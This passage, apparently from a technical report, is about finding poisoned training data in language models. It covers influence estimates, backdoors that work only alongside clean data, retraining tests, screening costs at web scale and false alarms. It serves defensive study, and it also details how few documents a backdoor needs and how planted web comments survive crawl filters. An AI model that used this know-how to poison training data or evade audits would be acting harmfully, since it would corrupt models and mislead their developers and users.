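(1/n)·∇f·u_S + (1/2n²)·u_S·H_f·u_S

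The first term is the usual sum of the documents' individual effects. In the second, H_f contains the curvatures of the query f, and H contains those of the training loss. Multiplying out the second term gives an interaction u_i·H_f·u_j for each pair of documents. A group of 250 documents has 31,125 pairs, so interactions that are tiny for any one pair can matter for the group.

In the cheese example, the correction supplies exactly what the sum misses.

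| Change | Sum of single effects | Sum with correction | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both documents, both needed | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Remove both documents, both needed | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add both documents, either enough | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Remove both documents, either enough | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The correction covers only interactions between pairs of documents. If a preference depended on three facts, f = a·b·c, then in a model that had learned none of them the slopes and curvatures would all be 0, and so would the corrected estimate for adding all three documents. Locating the unnamed city took at least three distances, so a poison made of scattered facts may well need three or more of them together.

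Sums can also fail because the parameters themselves don't move in proportion to the number of documents removed. Suppose five of the ten Icelandic documents in the earlier corpus have a warmth rating of 5 and the other five have a rating of 3. Removing the warmer five lowers the model's Icelandic parameter from 4 to 3, but their scores add up to a predicted fall of only 0.5. The scores are calculated as if the resistance from the Icelandic documents were fixed, but removing half of those documents also removes half of the resistance.

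Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct for this. With a single parameter, their method divides the sum by 1 − p and multiplies it by

1 + (p / (1 − p))·(h − 1)

where p is the group's share of the corpus and h is the group's average curvature divided by the corpus's. Here p is 0.05 and h is 10, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.78. That is closer to the true fall of 1, but still too small.

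### How the estimates compare with retraining

The first large test, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019), gave encouraging results for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training has a single best solution. The test used 1,700 groups from each of five datasets. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and most were made of similar examples. The rank correlation between a group's summed influence and its effect measured by retraining was 0.89 to 0.99, although the sums usually underestimated the size of the effect. In another dataset, where examples were grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them, the correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86.

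Koh and colleagues could not explain why the sums ranked groups so well, and they constructed artificial data for which the predicted effect had the opposite sign to a much more accurate estimate. This matters for poisoning because an attacker can deliberately choose documents that behave unusually together.

The results were worse for neural networks. Basu and colleagues improved on the sum for logistic regression, but neither the sum nor their correction correlated significantly with retraining for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Heo and colleagues later tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model. The sum's correlation with retraining ranged from strong to almost zero, and their interaction term raised it in every case, by up to 0.67.

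They also tried the method on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven tasks, they chose the 5% of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples that should most improve the model, then trained it on that selection. The average score was 63.0 with a random 5%, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 with examples chosen using the interaction term. On school mathematics, choosing by individual influence cut the score from 46.8 to 19.4. This is probably because the most influential examples resemble one another, so each adds little to the rest.

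That experiment provides evidence about documents that repeat each other, but much less about documents that are harmless separately and effective together. No one seems to have checked the interaction term on that kind of poison, so a corrected score can't replace retraining either.

### A poison that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues give the clearest example of training data that act only in combination, though their main experiments used harmless traits. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contain no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on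 this mixture replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture needed still produced no German. When the researchers fixed the size of the training set at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% with no poison, 59% when 30% of the lists were poison, and 0% when all of them were.

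Two other experiments suggest that the effect isn't peculiar to subliminal learning. In one, the poison was a set of replies to Michael that used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean examples were names from the same book that are still current. In the other, a small image classifier learned from pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers then tested it on other digits with the patch.

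| Poison | Trait | Poison without the clean examples | Poison with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Archaic bird names | writes like a person of the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Mislabelled digits | reads other digits as 7 | 10% | 61% |

The bird figures are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that the model had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% clearly were. The change from one column to the next is still far too large for lenient judging to explain.

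### Why clean examples strengthen the trigger

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, a way of fitting a formula that penalises large coefficients. In their account, each training example has up to two features that could account for the German trait. One is the task of continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the name Michael. Each poisoned example contains both, so the poison settles only their combined contribution, which must come to about 1 if 1 stands for the whole trait. The penalty decides how the credit divides:

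penalty = a·(task's share)² + c·(trigger's share)²

The task shapes the whole prompt and reply, while the trigger is a single word, so a small change in how the model treats the task is enough to account for the trait. This makes a much smaller than c. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the penalty is smallest when the trigger gets a/(a + c), or 3%, of the credit. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no number task, so it brings out almost none of the trait.

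Clean lists contain the task without the trait. Any credit given to the task now causes an error on each of them, so the credit moves to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poison's task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. For 5,000 poisoned lists, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. L is not a percentage of replies, so its closeness to the measured 72% means little. The formula also gives a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/n_p), which no amount of clean data can lift. With 500 poisoned examples the ceiling is 0.25.

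Activation measurements fit this account. An instruction to answer in German shifted the original model's activations by 736 units. In the model trained on the mixture, prompts that mentioned Michael produced a shift of 600 units in the same direction. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, so training had moved this model slightly towards German regardless of the name.

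The researchers acknowledge that the account is incomplete. It predicts that no amount of poison works without clean data, but a Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

### What this means for a defender's test

A defender who trains a model only on a suspected group could see no effect and wrongly clear it. The group has to be tested within its original training mixture, and a public dataset is a poor substitute for the rest of that mixture. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca's general instructions, the German replies disappeared.

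Removing documents can mislead as well. Removing the 100,000 clean lists would also end the German replies, so a defender who tried only that would blame the wrong documents. Replacing some of the suspects with clean look-alikes is riskier still. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, reducing the poison from 100% to 30% raised the rate of German replies from 0% to 59%. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different changes, so an estimate of one change's effect does not predict the effect of another.

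To show that two groups, A and B, act together, a defender needs four versions of the training set: one with neither group, one with each group alone, and one with both. The interaction is then

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction is zero if the effects add up. For the poisoned and clean number lists, it is 72 percentage points, which is the entire effect.

### Running the retraining test

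For a suspected group inside a known mixture, the test has six steps.

1. Choose the prompts and the scoring rule before training anything, and use prompts that played no part in tracing the group.
2. Train on the full mixture, from the saved starting model and with the original settings, to confirm that the disposition appears again.
3. Train on the mixture without the suspected group.
4. Train on the mixture without a random group of the same size, matched to the suspects in length and kind.
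5. Repeat the three training runs with several seeds, which are the numbers that fix the random parts of training such as the order of the data. Use the same seeds for each version.
6. Measure every model with and without each suspected trigger.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to study how language models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it. They trained five small models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they set aside sentences that matched a filter for the construction and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those 60,000, using the same initial weights and data order, and compared the result with that of removing random sentences of equal length and similar word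 frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 rules and all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. As another control, removing 60,000 sentences that shared words with the test questions also did less damage than removing the influential ones. Removing the sentences behind one rule lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that rule and 0.3 points on the others. A defender should also compare the effect on the suspected disposition with the effect on the model's other abilities, because removing a group that damages everything the model can do will often remove the disposition too. The groups here were far larger than a poison of 250 documents would be, and Dai and colleagues selected the sentences by their individual scores, so the study doesn't show whether the sentences interacted.

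Five seeds is a sensible minimum. If removing the suspects made no more difference than removing random documents, each pair of runs would be equally likely to come out either way. The chance of all five pairs pointing to the suspects would be 1 in 32. With only three pairs, it would be 1 in 8. A single run can also be badly misleading. In one setting with 500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues trained three models, and each model's highest rate of German replies was 30%, 0% and 0% respectively. Paulo and colleagues got their 12 runs per version by combining four starting points with three orders of the data.

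The original training settings matter for the same reason. With those 500 lists, the trait never appeared when the model learned from 64 or fewer examples at a time. In another series of experiments, it vanished when the researchers changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Removing documents also shortens training slightly. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to compensate and saw almost no difference, so this probably matters little when the group is small.

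Tests that leave out the trigger can miss a group's effect entirely. In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to a set of risky financial advice and mixed the set with clean instructions. The models gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with the trigger and 3% to 5% without it, which is about the original model's rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for features that are common in the suspected group and rare in the rest of the mixture. They can then delete a candidate feature from every document, leave the rest of the text in place, and train again. Deleting all the names from the number lists reduced German replies to 0% in each of the nine settings the researchers tried.

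### When a smaller model can stand in

Few defenders can retrain a large model fifteen times, so they may want to run the test on a smaller one, and there is some support for this. Paulo and colleagues trained models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on the same bad advice, and all of them became misaligned, though the examples that mattered most differed between models. Matlin and colleagues describe a study that used a 160-million-parameter model to identify the training text behind toxic language. Suppressing that text's effect during training cut toxicity at least fourfold in models of up to 1 billion parameters, although these models learned from the same corpus.

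The main risk is that the stand-in model learns nothing and the defender clears a working poison. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues review, archaic bird names alone gave GPT-4.1 a broad 19th-century persona but had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B. A poison that requires a model to combine scattered facts may also have no effect on a weaker stand-in, since GPT-4 combined such hints better than GPT-3.5 did. Because statistical traces rarely pass between model families, the stand-in should at least come from the suspect model's family.

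Models of similar size can also differ in how many poisoned documents they need to learn a trait. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German trait, while Gemma needed a few thousand in a smaller mixture. A stand-in model that shows the disposition is good evidence against the group, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence in its favour. If the stand-in cannot reproduce the disposition even from the full mixture, the defender learns nothing by comparing results with and without the group.

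### Why halving the data misleads

A defender with no suspects might try bisection, which programmers use to find the change that introduced a bug. They would split the training data in half, train on each half, keep the half that produces the disposition, and split again. If one document were responsible, 20 rounds would find it among a million. Even then, every round has to be right, and with a 5% chance of error per round, all 20 would be right only 36% of the time.

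Interactions between documents are a worse problem for a search that repeatedly halves the suspected group. If a behavior depends on two particular documents, a random split separates them half the time, and then neither half produces it. If it depends on ten, they all stay together in only about one split in 512. Splitting can also leave too few poisoned documents in each half to have an effect. Qwen learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Halving the full set of 105,000 lists, 5,000 of them poisoned, three times would leave about 625 poisoned lists. The next split would leave about 310 in each half, so both halves would probably look clean. The search would then stop with about 13,000 lists, 95% of them harmless.

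Halving a redundant group misleads in the opposite direction, because both halves show the disposition. About 300 random examples of the bad career advice had the same effect as the full set of 5,900, so halving that set four times would leave roughly 370 examples that still misalign a model. A defender who deleted only those would leave more than 5,500 others that do the same.

The defender can improve the method by halving only a suspected group and keeping the rest of the mixture in every run, so that the clean examples the poison depends on stay in place. If neither half produces the disposition, they can cut the group into smaller pieces and remove one piece at a time from the full mixture. This finds documents that are each necessary for the disposition, but it finds nothing when the poison has redundant copies. Splitting by source, date or shared theme is also better than splitting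 at random, because documents that one person planted are then more likely to stay together.

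## Cost and false alarms at web scale

Most of the methods described so far have run on thousands or a few million documents, but a pretraining corpus has billions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few public accounts of how developers build such a corpus. The Olmo developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules about web address, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. Academic papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents, and the final training mix held 3.87 billion.

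These steps change how much poison reaches the model, though they were not meant to find it. Deduplication reduces thousands of copies of one text to a single copy, but it would leave most of an aggregate-only poison in place because those documents differ from one another. Developers also repeat text they consider valuable, which would repeat any poisoned pages in it. For example, mathematical web pages supplied 34 billion tokens to the Olmo 3 pool and 152 billion to the training mix, so the model saw that text about four and a half times on average.

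### How much poison there is to find

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to find out how many documents a simple backdoor needs. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on up to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none reliably did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

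A pointwise filter could notice the gibberish in any one of these documents, so this poison isn't aggregate-only. The result shows how small a working poison can be, but a subtle one might need to be larger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that it sometimes doesn't. It reports on a model with 4 billion parameters and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.01% of the corpus, roughly 60 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model above, but after the last stage of training the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run.

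The slanted short answers in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned, rather than the number. Draganov and colleagues got the same effect from 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones as from 4,000 among 6,000. Nobody knows what share such a slant would need in pretraining. If it were 1%, a poisoner would have to supply 10 million documents in a corpus of a billion. In *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the researchers say they can't predict the smallest amount of poison needed for a given aim.

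Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned pretraining data with short comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. Each comment was written as a labelled exchange between a user and an assistant, a format the researchers call easy to filter out. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each one preferred the praised company in new comparisons. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Comments without the labels, which are harder to filter out, raised it by 17 to 20 points.

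At 0.001%, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model but by 11 in the largest, which trained on a corpus 20 times as big and so saw 20 times as many comments. Neither the comments' share of the corpus nor their count explains this on its own. Ordinary chat fine-tuning then removed most of the effect. In the largest model, 2 to 3 points remained, but none for the comments without labels. For that model, 0.001% of the corpus is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length.

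Few planted comments reach a corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how few by replacing real comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting anything online. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Of the replaced comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived filters like the ones used for Olmo 3. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages would add a planted comment to the corpus. Someone who wanted 250 such documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, and for 10,000 documents nearly 8 million. The estimate depends on one open set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in an archived page.

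Filters remove about 94% of the pages with planted comments, so the extracted text before filtering contains about 18 times as many of them as the finished corpus. The signal in a group that is all poison grows with the square root of its size, so searching the unfiltered text could make the same campaign stand out about four times as strongly. The defender would have to process many more documents, so this search makes most sense for rechecking a theme that already seems suspicious.

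### How often an alarm is right

Let r be the share of items that are poisoned, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

D·r / (D·r + F·(1 − r))

When poison is rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even an excellent detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm.

| What the defender checks | Poisoned share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are right |
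|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in a corpus | 250 in 1 billion | 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Documents in a corpus | 250 in 1 billion | 100% | 0.0001% | 1 in 5 |
| Customers' fine-tuned models | 1 in 1,000 | 56.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Customers' models already under suspicion | 1 in 10 | 56.2% | 1% | 86% |

In the first row, a detector that never misses a poisoned document also flags about a million clean ones. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. A language model can read them quickly, but when every poisoned document is harmless by itself, rereading the documents one at a time gives little new information.

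The audit figures in the last two rows come from the best result at a 1% false positive rate in the fine-tuning audit tests described earlier. The poisoned shares are invented. The same audit goes from nearly useless to quite good when the defender already has a reason to suspect the customer, such as an unusual account history or an odd dataset.

Lowering the false positive rate would help more than raising the detection rate, but a low rate is hard to measure. Even if none of the 100 benign audits by Egler and colleagues had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%, and at that rate only about 2% of alarms would be correct. They say both rates have to improve before anyone relies on such audits in production.

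A second audit helps much more if it uses different evidence, such as the data's origin, because repeating the same test is unlikely to produce independent mistakes. For example, a benign model that lost some of its safeguards in fine-tuning will look bad in every audit that checks for lost safeguards. If the mistakes were independent and the defender acted only when both audits raised an alarm, the share of alarms that are correct in the third row would rise from 5% to 76%, though the detection rate would fall to 32%.

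### What it costs to examine everything

Gradient scoring now takes relatively little compute. Reddy and colleagues scored their 939,343 fine-tuning examples in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100s, Nvidia AI chips. If compute grew in proportion to the number of examples, scoring a billion documents would take about 8,700 GPU-hours, or about nine hours on 1,000 of these chips.

The compute needed wouldn't grow evenly, because it also depends on the model, the number of checkpoints and the length of the documents. The gradients came from only the last four blocks of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, for a reported 92% speed-up. That was enough to find data that weaken safety in general. But in the test with insecure code, the signal appeared only in models that had already learned the bad behaviour, so a defender may need gradients from the suspect model itself. If compute is proportional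 to the number of parameters, a model with 70 billion would need about a million GPU-hours for the same billion documents. Scoring an earlier checkpoint as well, which helps with poisons the model has learned thoroughly, doubles the compute. Longer documents also take more compute, and those in the Olmo 3 pool average about 930 tokens.

Storage is the next problem. Reddy and colleagues keep 64 numbers per layer for each example. If each of the four blocks has seven layers of the relevant kind, as is typical, that takes about 7 kilobytes per document, or 7 terabytes per billion documents. TrackStar's 65,536 numbers per passage would take about 260 terabytes per billion passages. The defender has to read all of this back for every new set of queries. In a test with 233,000 examples and 1,000 queries, Li and colleagues found that the older method LoGra took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that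 time loading stored gradients. Their compressed version took 7 seconds. It needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage across their comparisons, but their largest test had 3.8 million examples, about 260 times fewer than a billion.

Reading every document with a small language model takes about as much compute as the less demanding gradient-scoring methods. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that labels documents by 18 properties, including topic, commercial bias and the countries a text concerns, and writes a one-sentence description of each document. It needs 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents on an H100, or 10,300 per billion. Running it on about 500 million web documents took about three and a half hours on 3,936 older A100 chips. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter labelling model that processed 23.6 billion documents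 in about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X chips, or about 3,800 GPU-hours per billion.

Neither model is built to detect poison, and both label one document at a time. But a defender can use their labels to group a whole corpus by theme, tone or country without paying to run a stronger model on it. A developer who already labels the corpus to improve its quality gets these groups at almost no extra cost.

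Retraining takes the most compute per result. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models each took about nine hours to train on four machines with H100 chips, or about 288 GPU-hours at the usual eight chips per machine. Testing one suspected group by retraining three versions with five seeds each would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. These models are small, and their 52 billion training tokens are about a hundredth of Olmo 3's training mix.

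A defender can replace some retraining with estimates of its effects. Min and colleagues compared the two using a 50-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. A baseline that relies on retraining took about 12 days to evaluate 100,000 candidate groups, while their estimates took 5 seconds after about six and a half hours of preparation. However, the rank correlation between their estimates and the real effects of retraining averaged only 0.36. This was twice the correlation of the best rival method, but it is only high enough for choosing which groups to test by retraining.

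Matlin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of methods for choosing pretraining data should count the cost of finding a criterion and inspecting the results, as well as the cost of training. The same applies to searches for poison. A filter that costs little to run on each document can be the most expensive option if people have to review a million false alarms.

### Running the cheap tests first

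It makes sense to screen in stages, with each stage examining only what the previous one found suspicious. The table shows an example for a billion documents, divided into a million groups of 1,000, where one group contains the poison. The costs are calculated from the figures above for a suspect model with 70 billion parameters. The values in the last column are invented.

| Stage | Documents examined | GPU-hours | Groups kept | Chance that the poisoned group stays in |
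|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every document and compare each group with a reference | 1 billion | 10,300 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Score the remaining documents with the suspect model's gradients | 1 million | 1,000 | 50 | 70% |
| Have a strong language model read each group and a person check its reports | 50,000 | under 100 | 5 | 80% |
| Retrain a small model with and without each group | – | 15,800 | 0 or 1 | 70% |

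The whole search takes about 27,000 GPU-hours. Scoring the entire corpus with the suspect model's gradients would take a million GPU-hours. Retraining once without each of the million groups would take 288 million GPU-hours, even with the small model.

The funnel makes this saving but misses more poison. It finds the poisoned group only 24% of the time, although no stage misses more than 40% of the time, because the stages' chances of catching it multiply. Each stage also fails on a different kind of poison.

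The first stage loses poisons that the grouping scatters. It also makes the largest cut, dropping 999,000 groups that no later stage examines. The second stage needs a query, so it can't begin until an audit has found a disposition to trace. It may also miss text whose gradients are small because the model has learned it well. The third stage suits scattered facts, where a reader can name what the documents share. It would probably discard the short pro-Reagan answers, which a fully informed judge could not recognise. For a suspected slant, the defender should use the reader to describe groups and the gradient scores to decide which ones to keep.

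The last stage uses a corpus of 52 billion tokens, about one eighteenth of the original. If the defender puts every suspected document into it, the poison's share rises about 18-fold. That hardly matters for a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents, but it could make a harmless slant look effective. If the defender reduces the poison in proportion to the corpus, a backdoor may disappear because too few documents remain. Running both versions would settle the question but take twice the compute.

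Retraining can also produce false alarms by chance. An innocent group passes the five-seed test 1 time in 32, so with five innocent groups the chance that at least one passes is about 15%. Repeating the test with new seeds on whichever group passed removes most of this risk.

Because the stages need such different amounts of compute, the defender can recover some of the lost poison with little extra compute. Suppose the first stage keeps 10,000 groups instead of 1,000, and its chance of keeping the poison rises to 80%. The second stage then takes about 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,000, and the overall chance of catching the poison rises from 24% to 31%. The defender can also run two low-compute first stages side by side, such as labelling and gradient scoring with a small model, and keep any group that either flags. If one keeps the poison 60% of the time, the other 50%, and their misses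 are independent, together they keep it 80% of the time.

The defender can also run the funnel again with different groups. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat favourable to the defence, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Grouping by source may expose documents that grouping by theme spread across several groups. But each new search produces new false alarms, so only the early stages take few enough resources to repeat many times.

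### Slants that nobody planted

False alarms come from real patterns as well as from chance. Many groups of documents share a slant, and some would shift a model trained on them, although nobody meant to influence one.

Fan communities, for example, can look coordinated because thousands of posts on a football forum praise the same club, use the same phrases and often come from the same city. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Terry found in 2026 that fine-tuning a model on preferences between sports teams shifted its political views on unrelated subjects. An election campaign produces large numbers of similar messages within a few weeks, many of them from sincere volunteers. Translated sources can look even more coordinated. A publisher that translates one country's newspapers brings that country's point of view to many subjects, and a translation program adds the same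 phrases to every article.

Ordinary business data can have strong effects too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, each training set had only 50 to 200 examples. One contained 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country music. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on this set, 51% of its answers to open questions about social groups contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

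Another set contained 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range that studies had tested, but the pieces emphasised whatever would sell the product. The resulting model was less willing to contradict users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.74 for the original. The researchers chose the topics for their main tests by hand, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* acknowledges that they could find only the shifts they thought to look for. The side effects of such data may therefore be wider than the tests showed.

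These sets would probably pass every stage of the funnel. Their documents share an unusual slant, gradient scores could connect them to the model's new views, a reader could describe the theme, and retraining would confirm that they cause the change. Retraining shows that a group of documents produces a disposition, but not why someone wrote them. The same thousand comments praising Citroën would be poison if a company wrote them for web crawlers to collect, but ordinary enthusiasm or advertising if people wrote them for human readers.

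Only evidence about origin can separate these cases. Useful signs include many accounts opened in the same week, the same claim under articles on unrelated sites, and comments added to old pages between two crawls. Graf and colleagues recommend comparing snapshots of a page over time and treating pages that accept comments without a login as higher risk. They found that WordPress accounts for 85% of the pages with comments, so a few changes there, such as requiring a login, would have a wide effect.

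Base rates also matter when judging whether a slanted group of documents was planted. Suppose 1 slanted group in 1,000 is planted, and a sudden burst of posts is 50 times as common in planted groups as in innocent ones. A group with such a burst then has only about a 5% chance of being planted, because innocent groups are far more numerous and some also have bursts, for example around elections and cup finals. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance to about 71%.

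These methods only work if developers keep the necessary records. When the Olmo 3 developers found several near-identical pages, they kept the most recently crawled one. This is reasonable for training, but it discards the older versions that would show when a comment first appeared. Saving the address, crawl date and a short fingerprint of each discarded page would preserve most of that information and take little storage.

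The defender doesn't always need to know the intent behind a group of documents. A developer who finds that supplement advertising makes a model agree with dangerous beliefs has good reason to remove it, whoever wrote it. Intent matters when an alarm leads to an accusation against a customer or contributor, and when the defender has to decide whether to look for more poison. A poisoner who planted one group of documents may have planted others, which isn't a concern with a fan forum.

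### What a wrong deletion costs

False alarms rarely remove enough text from a pretraining corpus to matter. Deleting a million clean documents to remove 250 poisoned ones would shrink a billion-document corpus by 0.1%, while the simple rules for Olmo 3 had already removed 84.6% of the crawled pages. The defender can therefore delete documents on weak evidence, even when only 1 flag in 4,000 is right. The filter also doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so removing 150 of the 250 would have been enough. A poisoner can respond by planting more documents, but a larger group is easier to find.

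The harm depends on which documents the filter removes. Idahl and colleagues review evidence that standard rules for cleaning web text discard 18% of high-quality tokens, and that a popular filter for educational value favours history and science over travel, business and entertainment. A filter that removes text expressing warmth towards one country would remove travel writing, cookery and forum posts by people who grew up there. The remaining text would be colder towards the country than the original web, and a model trained on it might be too. The filter would introduce this slant even if the data contained no poison.

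Deleting many documents can also do more harm than good. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to reduce a small model's toxic language by removing the documents that most influenced it. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing 50% cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

Missed poisons and false alarms are both riskiest in languages with few web pages. Graf and colleagues point out that a poisoner can more easily fill a large share of the available text in such a language. A false alarm there also removes a larger share of the usable training text.

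Instead of deleting text from risky pages, a defender can give it less weight, as Graf and colleagues suggest. This weakens a poison without losing the innocent text altogether. A defender can also limit how much any one source contributes, which would reduce both a planted slant and a fan forum's slant without having to tell them apart. The limit should apply to groups on all sides of a subject, or it will produce a new imbalance.

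At the rates in the third row of the earlier table, a fine-tuning service that rejected every model that triggered an alarm would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. It could instead hold the model back, ask the customer where the data came from, and use the answer to decide whether to run a longer audit. Most honest customers can name a supplier or show how they collected the examples, but an attacker can invent a story, so the company should check the customer's records.
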